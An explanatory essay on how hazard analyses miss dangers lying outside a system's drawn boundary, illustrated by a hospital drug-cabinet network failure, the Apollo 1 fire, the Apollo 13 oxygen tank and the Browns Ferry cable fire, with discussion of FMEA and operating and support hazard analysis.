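# Finding hazards that lie outside a system's boundary, in engineering and in AI deployments

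## What a system boundary is and why hazards are missed beyond it

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways in which a machine, a plant or a service could cause harm, and engineers do it before any accident has happened. It begins with a decision about what to search. A team that studies a passenger lift has to settle whether "the lift" includes the building's power supply, the mechanic who comes twice a year and the fire brigade that may one day need to use it. The system boundary is the line that the team draws between what it analyses and designs as the system and what it treats as the surroundings. (Most textbooks call the surroundings the "environment", by which they mean everything outside the line and not only nature.)

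Analysts look hardest for hazards inside a system's boundary, but serious accidents have started outside it, in ground tests, shared cables, temporary offices and power supplies. Often the danger had existed for a long time before an ordinary event triggered it. One hospital incident illustrates nearly all the terms needed to discuss whether anyone could have found such hazards beforehand, and how.

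### A frozen drug cabinet

Two physicians, Wears and Cook, describe the incident in *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure*. In 1994 a hospital installed computer-controlled cabinets that hold drugs and release them to nurses. By the time of the incident it had 40 cabinets, and a general-purpose network linked them to two central computers and to the hospital's information system. A safety interlock checked that a pharmacist had approved a current order for a drug before the cabinet released it. The hospital left this check switched off in the emergency department, where orders can't wait for approval.

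Two weeks before the incident, a hardware failure during an upgrade brought down the whole information system. Pharmacy staff turned the order check off so that nurses on the wards could still get drugs. They turned it back on when the system returned, but the system crashed again and they began turning the check off a second time. The procedure involved an exchange of messages for every item in every cabinet. That day, for reasons nobody established, it produced so many messages that they overloaded the cabinets, including one in the emergency department's resuscitation area.

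Half an hour after the procedure began, a woman in that department went into severe respiratory distress. A nurse went to the cabinet and found a dead keyboard and the message "Printer not available". Staff tried other cabinets and searched likely shelves. A pharmacist decided against opening the cabinet through its bypass because the drawers and bins weren't labeled with drug names. Staff found one drug in another treatment area, and runners fetched others from the pharmacy one floor below. It took thirty minutes to get her everything she needed. She later needed a breathing tube in intensive care, and went home after eight days without lasting harm.

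A loss is an outcome that the people responsible want to prevent, in this case a patient's death or injury from not getting a drug. A hazard is a state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable enough. A cabinet that doesn't release a drug on request is a hazard because, although it is only a nuisance on most days, it could kill a patient who can't breathe.

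A latent hazard is present but does no harm until something sets it off. Even before the incident at the hospital, message traffic from the order check could freeze cabinets that never used the check. The trigger is the event, often an ordinary one, that turns a latent hazard into an accident. In a fire, it is the ignition source. In the hospital, it was a pharmacy operator switching off a software feature for a good reason. Whether the shared network counts as a hazard or only as a cause of one, the frozen cabinet, depends on the level at which one looks. As the consultancy Acmena points out, the hazards of a subsystem can be causes of a hazard in the larger system.

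The network was also a support system, meaning something the main system needs in order to work or be safe. The electricity supply, the central computers and, that day, the runners were support systems too. A fault in a support system often causes trouble somewhere else. *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, a paper by Morris and Massie on NASA spacecraft, gives the example of electrical power. When the power fails, the vehicle loses control of its attitude (the direction it points), so the danger appears in the guidance system although the fault lies in the power system. A shared support system can also defeat a backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components through a single shared cause. One message storm slowed many cabinets at once, so the cabinet down the corridor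 was a less reliable backup than it appeared.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard-analysis method that works down from losses to their causes, defines a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal. For the order check, the pharmacy operators were clear that these components were the information system, the pharmacy computers and the cabinets on the wards. They assumed that the procedure would not affect the emergency cabinets, because those did not use the check. The operators were relying on the system's nominal boundary, which is the boundary that designers and documents state. A nominal boundary may leave out things that the system depends on or affects, and this one left out the emergency cabinets, which were on the same network.

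*Setting a Safety Boundary*, a textbook chapter that retells the incident, uses it to explain a quarrel that followed. Doctors and nurses condemned the dispensing system because a patient had nearly died, while managers praised it because the patient had lived. The doctors and nurses were judging only the machines, but the managers were judging the machines and staff together. Nobody had said whether the patient was part of the system either, though the chapter allows that leaving the patient out is fairly sensible when assessing a drug dispenser.

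The choice of boundary still affects what an analyst looks for. An analyst who leaves the patient outside it treats a cabinet that stays shut as the hazard, and studies cabinets. Including the patient changes the hazard to a patient who goes too long without a drug, so the analyst also has to study the runners, the unlabelled drawers and the stock in other rooms. The managers' verdict looks weak wherever the boundary is drawn, because they counted improvisation and luck as features of the design. The nurses evidently found the verdict weak too, because they began hoarding drugs, which undid the stock control that the hospital had bought the cabinets for.

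### Two definitions of a hazard

Safety engineers disagree about what a hazard is. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines it as a system state or set of conditions that, together with some worst-case set of conditions in the surroundings, will lead to a loss. The US military's standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines it more loosely, as any real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event ending in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012). The 2012 text is still current, as amended by the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

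The definitions differ first on where a hazard can be. People in aviation often call a mountain in an aircraft's path a hazard, and under the military definition it can be one. Leveson treats the mountain as part of the surroundings and the hazard as an aircraft flying too close to it, which an engineer can do something about.

Definitions of "hazard" also differ on whether the state "could" or "will" lead to an accident. Leveson objects to "could" because almost any state could lead to an accident. An aeroplane in the air could crash, but an air transport system can't keep its planes on the ground. Leveson therefore uses "hazard" only for states that the system should never be in, such as two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. This keeps the list short, and even a very complex system seldom has more than a dozen high-level hazards. Engineers can then invert each hazard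 into a requirement, such as that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

An analyst who follows the military standard may end up with a much longer list of hazards. The Department of Defense's method for sorting the list is to rate each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic (such as a death or a loss of at least $10 million), and by probability, from frequent to improbable (generally less than one in a million). A table converts the two ratings into a level of risk.

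Probability is where the hospital's planners went wrong. They knew that a mechanical failure could stop a cabinet, Wears and Cook report, and they set the matter aside because few drugs are urgent and because a "crash cart", a trolley with drugs for cardiac arrest, stood ready. A probability rating leaves room for that kind of reasoning. Leveson's definition doesn't, at least at this stage, since the analyst has to suppose the worst patient at the worst moment. A patient who is desperately ill and not yet in cardiac arrest is one that the crash cart could not fully serve. (The hospital made no formal risk assessment at all, so neither definition really had its chance.)

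A drawback of Leveson's definition is that a hazard must be a state of the system, so analysts have to decide what the system includes before they can identify its hazards. The military definition lets an analyst record "emergency cabinets share a network with the wards" without first deciding whose network it is. The Department of Defense also defines a system broadly, as hardware, software, material, facilities, personnel, data and services together, and requires analysts to consider interfaces, the operational environment and the whole life-cycle, so on paper very little is left out. But contractors have to perform the standard's detailed tasks only when the contract names them. These tasks include an analysis of operating and support hazards and another for systems-of-systems (interdependent systems that jointly provide some capability).

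### Where to draw the line, and where to stop

According to Leveson, a system is an abstraction, so whoever defines it can draw its boundary anywhere. She says the most useful boundary includes the conditions related to an accident over which the designers have some control. We expect designers to remove hazards, so hazards should be conditions they can change.

For a chemical plant, for example, the loss is the death or injury of people who live nearby. Whether a leak kills anyone depends on the wind, where people are at the time and how well the town has prepared for an emergency. The plant's designers control none of these, but they do control whether the chemicals escape. So the boundary goes around the plant, and the hazard is an uncontrolled release of chemicals.

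For the drug cabinets, the rule gives the manufacturer and the hospital different boundaries, and both are correct. The manufacturer controls the cabinet and its software, including the useless error message. The hospital controls which systems share a network, what the crash cart holds and who the pharmacy warns before it changes a setting.

One objection is that any boundary could be wider. An analysis of a plant could also take in the town, the planning authority that let people build houses there, and the legislature that wrote the planning law. Each step outwards brings in more hazards. *Setting a Safety Boundary* notes that a larger system needs more time, people and money, and that if those are fixed the analysis gets thinner. The chapter also concedes that there is no prescribed method for deriving a boundary. Every analysis must stop somewhere, and a critic can always point to something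 just beyond it. The control rule seems to make this worse, because it gives designers a respectable reason to ignore whatever they don't control.

Leveson accepts most of this and calls the choice of boundary arbitrary, but replies that every system is part of a larger one, which has control over the larger hazards. A plant designer cannot move the houses, but a local government can keep them away through zoning and can plan an evacuation. The analysis should therefore start with the larger sociotechnical system, which includes people and organisations as well as machines, and then assign each designer the requirements within that designer's control. The plant's designers also have a duty to give the town the information it needs for its emergency plans.

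Starting with a wide boundary can also be cheaper. Some dangers of a rocket launch can be dealt with in the spacecraft, the launch site, the procedures or the control system. A team that looks only at the spacecraft has to deal with them all there and accept the compromises that brings.

Leveson's example of an automatic door shows that hazard analysis has to start with the larger system, because studying the door alone can't reveal which hazards apply. For the door by itself, the one obvious hazard is that it closes on somebody. In a building, people may also need to escape a fire, so the door should open whenever anyone requests it. On a train, that same rule becomes deadly between stations.

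This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but only partly settles where to stop. The larger system also has a boundary, and Leveson offers no formula for drawing it. Hazards are whatever the stakeholders agree is important to avoid, and finding them takes expertise and judgement. By this reasoning, an analyst may responsibly stop at the plant fence if somebody else is dealing with the hazards beyond it. Nobody had done so in the hospital. Nurses and emergency physicians objected, but they were not on the planning team, and colleagues dismissed their objections as obstructive. According to Wears and Cook, the US medical regulator defined a medical device too narrowly to cover the cabinets, and would have been poorly placed to judge them in their real setting anyway.

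### How hazards end up outside

A hazard can fall outside a boundary because of the function of the part that causes it. Designers give less thought to parts with an auxiliary job than to those that do the main job, especially if the auxiliary part is there for safety. The order check was such a part. Another is TCAS, a device on airliners that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its designers had to consider that TCAS might itself contribute to a near-collision or to a pilot losing control of the aircraft.

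Other hazards come from neighbouring systems. The cabinets and the information system were nominally separate but ran on the same network, which Wears and Cook call "inapparent coupling". For machines packed close together, engineers use zonal hazard analysis, which examines an installation space by space. A system can also harm its neighbours. Leveson cites a list of losses for a probe to an icy moon that includes causing another mission to fail, for instance by overusing the antennas that both depend on or by damaging the launch pad. Engineers who listed only harm to their own mission would have missed this loss.

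Third, a hazard can arise at a time the designers didn't consider. They picture normal operation, but accidents also happen during tests, repairs and upgrades. The Department of Defense counts maintenance, test, storage and transport among a system's "modes" and wants the risk assessed in all of them. The cabinets froze during the long recovery from a failed upgrade, which nobody had included in their picture of how the cabinets would work. A boundary can also become outdated, as when companies build dangerous plants far from any town and people move closer over the years because the land is cheap or the jobs are there.

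Finally, a hazard can fall outside the boundary because another organisation owns or designed the equipment. Military programmes call some of this "government-furnished equipment" and often accept it as is. Each item may be safe in the setting its designers had in mind, but Leveson warns that the safety rules built into separate systems may not control the hazards of the combination, and that accidents often occur where the responsibilities of two controllers meet. For example, confusion over who was keeping two aircraft apart contributed to their collision above the German town of Überlingen.

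The hospital's hazard lies outside the system's boundary in function, place, time and ownership. Because one hazard can fit all four categories, they are more useful as prompts for an analyst than as a way to sort accidents.

Hazards of this sort often result from decisions by people who were nowhere near the accident. The standard account of how this happens is the psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000), which separates active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts, such as slips and broken rules, by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short-lived. At Chernobyl, the immediate trigger of the explosion was that operators violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, or "resident pathogens", are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers introduce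 into the system, sometimes years before an accident. They can remain harmless until they combine with an active failure, which gives analysts a chance to find and repair them first.

Reason adds that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be. Switching off the order check in the emergency department was sensible, but it also led the pharmacy to believe that those cabinets were not at risk. Latent conditions are a broader class than latent hazards. The unlabelled drawers, for example, hurt nobody by themselves, but they removed a way to recover. The hospital fits Reason's scheme awkwardly in one respect, because its trigger was an operator trying to get drugs to patients, which was hardly a failure.

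### Analyses that go part by part

Many engineers look for hazards with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists a system's components in a table, then works out how each one might fail and what each failure would do. The table for a drug cabinet would include rows for the drawer lock, the keyboard and the network card. For example, if the lock jams, the drawer stays shut and the nurse can't get the drug.

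An FMEA covers its list thoroughly, but the list comes from someone's drawing of the system, so the analysis has the same boundary as the drawing and anything omitted gets no row. Morris and Massie point out that, for each row, the analyst also assumes that the component's inputs are correct, that it operates in a proper environment, and that nobody has made a mistake in assembling or maintaining it. Those assumptions exclude much of what could affect a component from outside. They also leave the analyst looking for faults, although an accident can happen without one. During the message storm, the network was functioning normally and the cabinets were busy processing messages, so a row for "network card fails" would not have caught the problem.

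Morris and Massie call the use of such methods to find system hazards an error of the third kind, meaning the right answer to the wrong problem. They think it may be worse than overlooking something because it creates false confidence. They consider FMEA excellent for examining components in detail, but want it to follow an analysis that starts from the functions of the whole system and everything that relies on them. *RIL-1101* (2014), a draft report on digital systems, is more critical, and describes FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes) as ineffective when the causes are spread throughout a system.

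Wears and Cook doubt that a better method would have saved the hospital from its message storm. Failures that emerge from the interaction of independently designed parts seem to them almost impossible to foresee except in the most general terms, and even the investigation afterwards could not explain the storm. But foreseeing the problem in general terms might have been enough. The hospital could have asked what a nurse should do when a cabinet won't open and the patient can't wait, without predicting the storm. Wears and Cook suggest that working through a few such scenarios could have led the hospital to put more drugs on the crash cart.

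## Apollo 1 and Apollo 13: dangers in ground tests and ground equipment

Designers picture a spacecraft in flight, but technicians first spend months powering it up, filling it, draining it and moving its parts with cranes. Two accidents in NASA's Apollo programme began during this work. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts on the pad. In April 1970, an oxygen tank burst on the way to the Moon because ground staff had unknowingly damaged it two weeks before launch.

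### A rehearsal in pure oxygen

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee lay strapped into a command module, the crew's cabin, on top of an unfuelled rocket at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. They were rehearsing a countdown. NASA called this a "plugs out" test because the spacecraft switches to its own power towards the end, as it would at launch. The mission is now better known as Apollo 1, but NASA then called it Apollo 204, so the board it set up that day to investigate was named the Apollo 204 Review Board (1967).

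Technicians had shut the hatches and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure of the air outside. At that pressure, the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air. In space it would have held oxygen at only about 5 pounds per square inch, so fire was a greater danger in the rehearsal than it would have been in flight.

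The cabin also held many kinds of combustible material close to possible ignition sources, according to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*. These included nylon netting, Velcro, foam padding and a flammable coolant. Engineers had hung the netting to keep dropped objects from falling in among the equipment, and the flames travelled along it.

The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Investigation and Analyses* says the cabin burst about 15 seconds after the crew first reported a fire, and estimates that the atmosphere inside was lethal about 11 seconds later. The Board's *Origin and Propagation of Fire* calculates that only three or four ounces of burning nylon could have raised the pressure enough to burst the cabin, if the walls had absorbed none of the heat.

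The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. White's job was to remove it, and people watching the hatch window on a television monitor saw movement that suggested he was reaching for the handle. The first step in the emergency drill was to open a valve that vented the cabin, but flames probably kept Grissom from reaching it. The Board estimated that opening it would have delayed the rupture by less than a second. The three men died from breathing toxic gases.

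The Board did not conclusively identify any single ignition source for the fire. It thought the most probable cause was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side, where power wiring ran past the equipment that controlled the cabin atmosphere. Its fire specialists photographed one bundle of wires there that a small metal door may have chafed whenever someone opened or closed it. But the fire had destroyed much of the evidence, and burning insulation exposes wires, which then arc, so an arc mark may be a result of a fire rather than its cause.

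The Board never found the trigger, but it easily identified the hazard, which was a sealed cabin full of pressurised oxygen, netting and live wires, with three people who couldn't get out. It could recommend changes to nearly all of these conditions without knowing which wire had failed.

### Why nobody classed the test as hazardous

The Board also found that the organisations responsible for planning, running and safeguarding the test had failed to identify it as hazardous. Much of what went wrong outside the spacecraft followed from this. Neither the astronauts nor the pad crew had a procedure for a fire inside the cabin. The emergency equipment nearby was no use in heavy smoke, and the way out had steps, sliding doors and sharp turns. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*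 (1968), it took about five minutes to open the hatches, eight or nine for the first firemen to arrive, and at least twelve for the first doctors.

*Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, notes that Kennedy's plans for "hazardous" operations already included many of the emergency practices the Board recommended. The test would have had precautions that it lacked if it had been classified as hazardous. The centre's Safety Office regarded the finding about classification as the key to the entire report.

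North American Aviation, which built the command module, wrote the test procedures, and its own safety staff checked them for hazards. The company then had to send the hazardous ones for approval to Kennedy's Safety Office and to the Air Force, which ran the launch range. Recognised hazardous operations included loading propellant, pressure testing, handling explosives or toxic or radioactive material, and working with hazardous gases. A countdown rehearsal on an unfuelled rocket doesn't seem to fit any of these categories unless oxygen counts as a hazardous gas, and evidently nobody treated it as one.

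Reviewers had classed the plugs-out procedure as not hazardous when they examined it for an earlier Apollo spacecraft that flew without a crew. After that, the procedure had to go back to the Safety Office only if a change made it hazardous. In the autumn of 1966, the planners decided that the crew should go through the whole test as they would on launch day, which meant closing the hatch normally and running the test on oxygen. They also added an emergency exit drill at the end. These changes clearly warranted a second review, but the company did not submit the new version for safety approval.

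The arrangement was circular, since somebody had to notice a new hazard before the people whose job was noticing hazards would look at the procedure again. Even the procedures that did reach them often came late. The rules allowed at least 30 days for review, but some arrived with two days to spare, and changes to approved procedures sometimes came out on the day of the test. For the plugs-out test itself, the engineers issued 209 pages of revisions the evening before and four more that morning. (The Board concluded that this did not contribute to the accident, though it left staff too little time to learn the procedure.)

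After the fire, everyone knew the spacecraft was dangerous. When investigators took the wreck apart, NASA safety staff reviewed all the procedures for handling it and, during selected operations, checked that fire and medical support was present.

The Senate committee thought there was no adequate explanation for why so many experienced people missed the danger. It reported the only one it had been offered, which was that NASA officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. Because a fire needs fuel, oxygen and something to ignite it, they believed this was enough to prevent one.

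This reasoning leaves the hazard in place and relies entirely on there being no trigger, an approach that also failed in the fuel tank of TWA Flight 800. Preventing every possible spark is very difficult in a cabin with this much wiring. The committee blamed NASA's long record of successful tests in pure oxygen for making people overconfident. Those tests were decent evidence that sparks were rare, but they gave no evidence of how a fire would develop if a spark did occur, and the committee pointed out that the dangers of fire in pure oxygen were already well documented. The astronauts had the right to refuse to board a spacecraft they thought unsafe, but *Moonport* quotes Frank Borman, an astronaut on the Board, as testifying that "none of us" had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft.

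### What NASA changed after the fire

Engineers in Houston built a full-scale copy of the cabin, reproduced the conditions of the test without a crew, and set it alight. The copy burned much as the spacecraft had. Full scale mattered because burning nylon netting throws off molten drops that start new fires several inches away, so the flames spread faster than laboratory tests on small samples had suggested. The Board recommended that NASA use such mock-ups, equipped as for flight, to determine the risk of fire, and that it severely restrict the amount and location of combustible material in the cabin. The Board also wanted a hatch that the crew could open in two or three seconds instead of the minute and a half the old one took.

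The Board recognized that a quick exit helps only on the ground, because a crew in space has nowhere to go. It also recognized that fire protection must not create some other serious danger. Adding a second gas to dilute the oxygen, for example, makes the crew depend on equipment to detect and control the mixture, so the Board asked for more study instead of ordering the change. By January 1968 the Senate committee could report many changes in design, operations, management and procedures. Later Apollo crews had a hatch that opened outwards, and on the pad their cabin held a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen.

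NASA also looked for the same danger elsewhere in the spacecraft. Engineers examined the high-pressure oxygen system in the service module, the section behind the cabin that carries supplies and the main engine, but they did not recognise how dangerous the design was. The system's tanks held oxygen, combustible insulation and electrical wiring together, much as the cabin had.

### The oxygen tank on Apollo 13

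The service module carried two oxygen tanks, which supplied oxygen for the crew to breathe and for the fuel cells that made electricity. Each held up to 320 pounds of very cold, dense oxygen. Two heaters in each tank kept up the pressure as oxygen left the tank, and two fans stirred the oxygen. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident*, each tank also contained about a pound of Teflon, mostly as wire insulation. A thermostatic switch on each heater was meant to cut the current when the temperature reached about 80°F (27°C).

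The spacecraft ran its heaters at 28 volts, as the original 1962 tank specification assumed. At Kennedy, technicians used a 65-volt ground supply because it pressurized the tanks faster. In 1965 the prime contractor (North American, later North American Rockwell) revised the specification to allow for the higher voltage, but Beech Aircraft, which made the tanks, did not have the switches changed. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* records that the switches were rated for only 30 volts. They could carry the larger current while closed, but they could not interrupt it without damage.

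For years this made no difference, because a full tank stayed so cold that the switches never had to open on the ground or in flight. Beech checked that the switches opened and closed, but only in an oven with no heater current flowing through them. NASA, North American and Beech all reviewed the documents without noticing the mismatch.

A problem with emptying the tank finally exposed it. In October 1968, workers at North American's plant forgot to remove one bolt before lifting out the shelf that held the two tanks. The shelf rose about two inches before the lifting fixture broke and it fell back. The jolt may have displaced a loosely fitting tube through which technicians filled and drained tank no. 2. The shelf passed its tests afterwards, but nobody filled the tank with liquid oxygen, and the tests could not have revealed a leak at that tube. North American then installed the shelf in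 the service module that flew on Apollo 13.

In March 1970, during a countdown rehearsal at Kennedy, technicians tried to reduce both oxygen tanks to about half full by blowing in oxygen gas to push the liquid out. Tank no. 1 behaved normally, but tank no. 2 went down only to 92 percent. On 27 March, after discussions with staff in Houston and at both companies, they tried again at higher pressure and failed. They then decided to boil the oxygen off, switching on the heaters at 65 volts and, an hour and a half later, the fans. After six hours the tank was still 35 percent full, so they began repeatedly raising the pressure to about 300 pounds per square inch and releasing it. The tank was empty after five cycles, by which time the heaters had run for about eight hours.

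At some point early in those eight hours, the tank warmed past 80°F and the switches started to open, but the current arced across the gap and welded them shut. In later tests, parts of the heater tube reached about 1000°F (540°C), hot enough to crack or destroy the nearby Teflon insulation. Nobody realized that the switches had failed, although ammeters on the control panel would have shown that the heaters were still drawing current, and the tank's temperature reading had gone off the top of its scale.

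The technicians were not reckless. The document Kennedy used to write its procedures limited the heaters' voltage and current but not how long they could run, and the staff stayed within those limits. They assumed the switches protected the tank. Their improvised method also went through NASA's normal system for approving changes.

The officials who then had to decide whether the tank could fly focused on the loose tube. They established that the tank could be filled and that a short circuit caused by the tube would release too little energy to matter. Replacing the shelf would have taken at least 45 hours and might have damaged something else. Many of the officials did not know how long the heaters had been on, and those who did saw no danger in it. No one mentioned the dropped shelf. The Board believed the officials would have replaced the tank if they had known the heaters had run so long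 with failed switches.

From then on the tank was dangerous whenever it held oxygen and had power, including on the pad with people working around it. The crew launched on 11 April and at first ran the fans without an explosion. Nearly 56 hours in, Mission Control asked them to stir the tanks again. Within seconds a fan wire short-circuited and the arc set fire to its insulation. The circuit had fuses, but they let through enough energy to start a fire. About a minute and a half after the fans came on, the tank failed. The escaping oxygen blew off a panel of the service module, and the other tank began to leak. With its oxygen and electricity running out, the crew used the lunar lander as a lifeboat and got home.

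The Board blamed the accident on an unusual combination of mistakes and an unforgiving design, not on statistical chance. It recommended removing the wiring and the unsealed fan motors from contact with the oxygen, or otherwise ensuring that an electrical fault could not start a catastrophic fire. It also recommended using as little Teflon and aluminium as possible near potential ignition sources, and running a new test programme with attention to operational problems. This time it told NASA to re-examine ground systems that held dense oxygen as well as spacecraft and launch vehicles.

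### Analysing what people do to a system

A failure modes analysis of Apollo 13's oxygen tank could have listed "thermostatic switch fails closed". But the switch was adequate for the spacecraft's 28-volt supply, and the ground supply was someone else's equipment. An operation connected the switch to the ground supply, so the analysis needs to start from operations.

Operating and support hazard analysis is meant to ensure that procedures do not introduce new hazards, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Data Item Description (DID): Operating and Support Hazard Analysis*. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already listed it among the standard types of hazard analysis, and it is Task 206 in the current standard.

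The analyst goes through everything that people will do to the system. For each activity the analyst looks at the procedure, the order of its steps, whatever else is going on at the same time, and the tools and buildings involved. Because the Department of Defense counts people as part of the system, mistakes such as a forgotten bolt belong in the analysis. The analyst then proposes changes to the design, the support equipment or the procedure, along with any warnings, training and emergency plans. There is no fixed format. For the Apollo 13 tank, a short version might look like this:

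| Operation | Equipment | Energy | Hazard | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting out the oxygen shelf | Crane, lifting fixture, bolts | Mechanical | A forgotten bolt jars the tank and shifts the fill tube | Count the bolts; then fill and empty the tank with liquid oxygen as a check |
| Pressurising a full tank | 65-volt ground supply, heaters | Electrical heat | The switches cannot interrupt this current if the tank ever gets warm | Fit switches rated for 65 volts and test them under load |
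| Boiling off the oxygen | 65-volt ground supply, heaters, fans | Electrical heat, for hours | The switches weld shut and the heaters ruin the wire insulation | Limit the time; watch the ammeter; cut the power by hand at 80°F |
| Refilling the tank and running the fans | Fan wiring, dense oxygen | Electrical arc, then combustion | Damaged insulation catches fire | Replace any tank that has overheated |

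The controls in the third row are cheap. They amount to a clock and a technician who knows what the ammeter ought to show.

The plugs-out test would need only one row. The operation is running a countdown with the crew sealed in, and the equipment includes live wiring and nylon netting. The hazard is a fire that the crew cannot escape, which the analyst can list without saying where a spark would come from. Possible controls are removing the netting and having a rescue team at the hatch.

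### What the analysis depends on

Such a table is easy to fill in after the accident. If an analyst in 1969 had asked what would stop the heaters from overheating, everyone concerned would have said the thermostatic switches, and the analyst would probably have written that in the last column. The answer was wrong, and the analysis depends on the accuracy of such answers. Under Task 206, the analyst does evaluate whether equipment meant to reduce a risk is adequate. Here that meant asking whether anybody had seen a switch open at 65 volts. Nobody had, and a single test under load would have shown whether the switches worked. The Apollo 13 Review Board wanted NASA and its main contractors to understand their suppliers' parts in more detail, which is the kind of knowledge the analyst would have needed.

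The row for boiling off the oxygen raises a different difficulty, because technicians invented that operation only about two weeks before launch. The Department of Defense requires contractors to update the analysis after operational changes "as necessary", so somebody has to judge when an update is necessary. NASA's staff did consult the right organisations about the new procedure, but mostly by telephone, and some of what they heard was incomplete or wrong. The Board recommended that when a critical subsystem behaves abnormally shortly before launch, officials should hear about every previous anomaly in that piece of equipment, even those already explained, and should not decide whether it can fly without a specialist who knows it in detail. Under that rule, officials would have heard about the dropped shelf, and a specialist might have questioned the eight hours of heating.

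On paper, Task 206 avoids the circular screening that let the plugs-out test through, because the analyst examines procedures to find out whether they are hazardous. But the analysis takes place only if the contract names the task, and the contract can also list particular items to be "examined or excluded". A customer in 1966 could reasonably have saved money by excluding tests that reviewers had already classed as safe, and then the analyst would never have examined the plugs-out procedure.

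## Browns Ferry: a candle, a cable room and the wiring that safety systems shared

One of the most serious accidents in American nuclear power also began with a job that nobody regarded as dangerous. On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for about seven and a half hours and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems and many of its neighbour's, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). Each reactor had two sets of safety equipment in case one failed, but the fire disabled equipment in both sets because their cables ran through the same space.

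### The candle and the fire

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had two reactors running at Browns Ferry and a third under construction. Units 1 and 2 shared a control room. In the cable spreading room beneath it, cables from the control room fanned out to the rest of the plant, some of them through a wall into the Unit 1 reactor building. The plant kept the air pressure in that building slightly low, so that air would leak in and radioactive material would not leak out. Every hole for cables therefore needed an airtight seal.

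A design change had called for more cables, and workers had opened one of the seals to pull them through. They packed the hole with temporary polyurethane foam and, before fitting the permanent material, held a candle near it to check for leaks. If the flame bent towards the hole, air was leaking. The test was common in the industry at the time (Taylor and McGrattan, 2025, *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions*), but on this occasion the flame set fire to the foam.

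The hazard that the candle triggered was a highly combustible foam seal packed around cables whose insulation also burned. People in the industry had reason to know about the foam. Taylor and McGrattan list three bulletins on foam fires from the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear plants until the NRC took over in January 1975. One is titled "Foamed Polyurethane Fire Proves Difficult to Control".

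The draught helped carry the fire through the wall. In the spreading room, the fire damaged only a few feet of cable, partly because the room had a carbon dioxide extinguishing system. On the other side of the wall, it burned through an area of about 40 by 20 feet packed with cables. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) puts the number of cables damaged, or presumed damaged, at 1,611. *Circuit Analysis* (LaChance, Nowlen and colleagues, 2000), a Sandia National Laboratories study for the NRC, reports that they ran through 117 conduits (metal pipes that enclose cables) and 26 trays.

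Plant staff thought using water on electrical cables was too risky. The fire department from the nearby town of Athens arrived at 1:45 pm, Nuclear Engineering International reports, but staff did not let it use water until about 7 pm. The fire in the reactor building was out by 7:45.

### Keeping the core cool

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Water has to carry that heat away or the fuel will be damaged. According to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, operators shut down Unit 1 at 12:51 pm, about half an hour after the fire began. Three minutes later they were losing the electrical boards that powered the cooling systems.

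The instruments were also confusing. One panel showed all the emergency cooling pumps running, while other readings showed that the reactor was in a normal state and did not need them. Lights on the control panels glowed brightly, dimmed and went out.

At about 1 pm the main steam valves closed, as they are designed to do when their controls fail. This cut off steam to the condenser, which normally turns it back into water, and to the main feedwater pumps, which ran on it. The two high-pressure backup systems had also failed. The operators still had pumps that worked at low pressure, so at 1:20 they opened relief valves to let steam out into a large pool of water. Once the pressure had dropped, a condensate booster pump could push water into the reactor. The water level, normally 5.08 metres above the fuel, never fell below 1.22 metres above it, and then recovered.

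Around 6 pm the relief valves closed because they had lost their compressed air supply. The pressure rose again, so the booster pump could no longer get water in, and for nearly four hours the operators had only the pumps that serve the control rods. They got the relief valves working again at 9:50 pm and established normal shutdown cooling the next morning.

Accounts differ on how close Unit 1 came to disaster. *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* includes an argument that cooling was adequate throughout and that operators had other options, such as borrowing a pump from Unit 2 or reviving one of the backup systems with a short piece of pipe stored nearby. What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire* says the core was only about an hour from no longer being covered by water. In 2013 the NRC credited "creative action" by the operators with preventing damage to the reactor.

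These accounts can be reconciled. The water stayed well above the fuel, but only because people kept finding ways to pump more in. Several of the unused options required someone to open valves or fit pipes by hand while the fire was still affecting the plant. The booster pump was part of the plant's ordinary machinery, not its emergency equipment, so, as with the runners in the hospital, the rescue came from outside what the designers had counted as the safety system.

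### Why both divisions failed

The designers had split each unit's electrical system into two divisions, either of which could keep the reactor safe if the other was lost completely. A circuit diagram would show the two divisions as separate, because it shows how wires are connected but not which ones lie next to each other.

According to the NRC, the most significant loss of redundant equipment came from the wiring for indicator lamps. These lamps showed operators the state of the plant's electrical power, and their wires were connected to the control circuits of both divisions. Designers believed that the resistor they had put in each lamp circuit would isolate it, so they treated the lamp wires as belonging to neither division and let wires from both run in the same trays.

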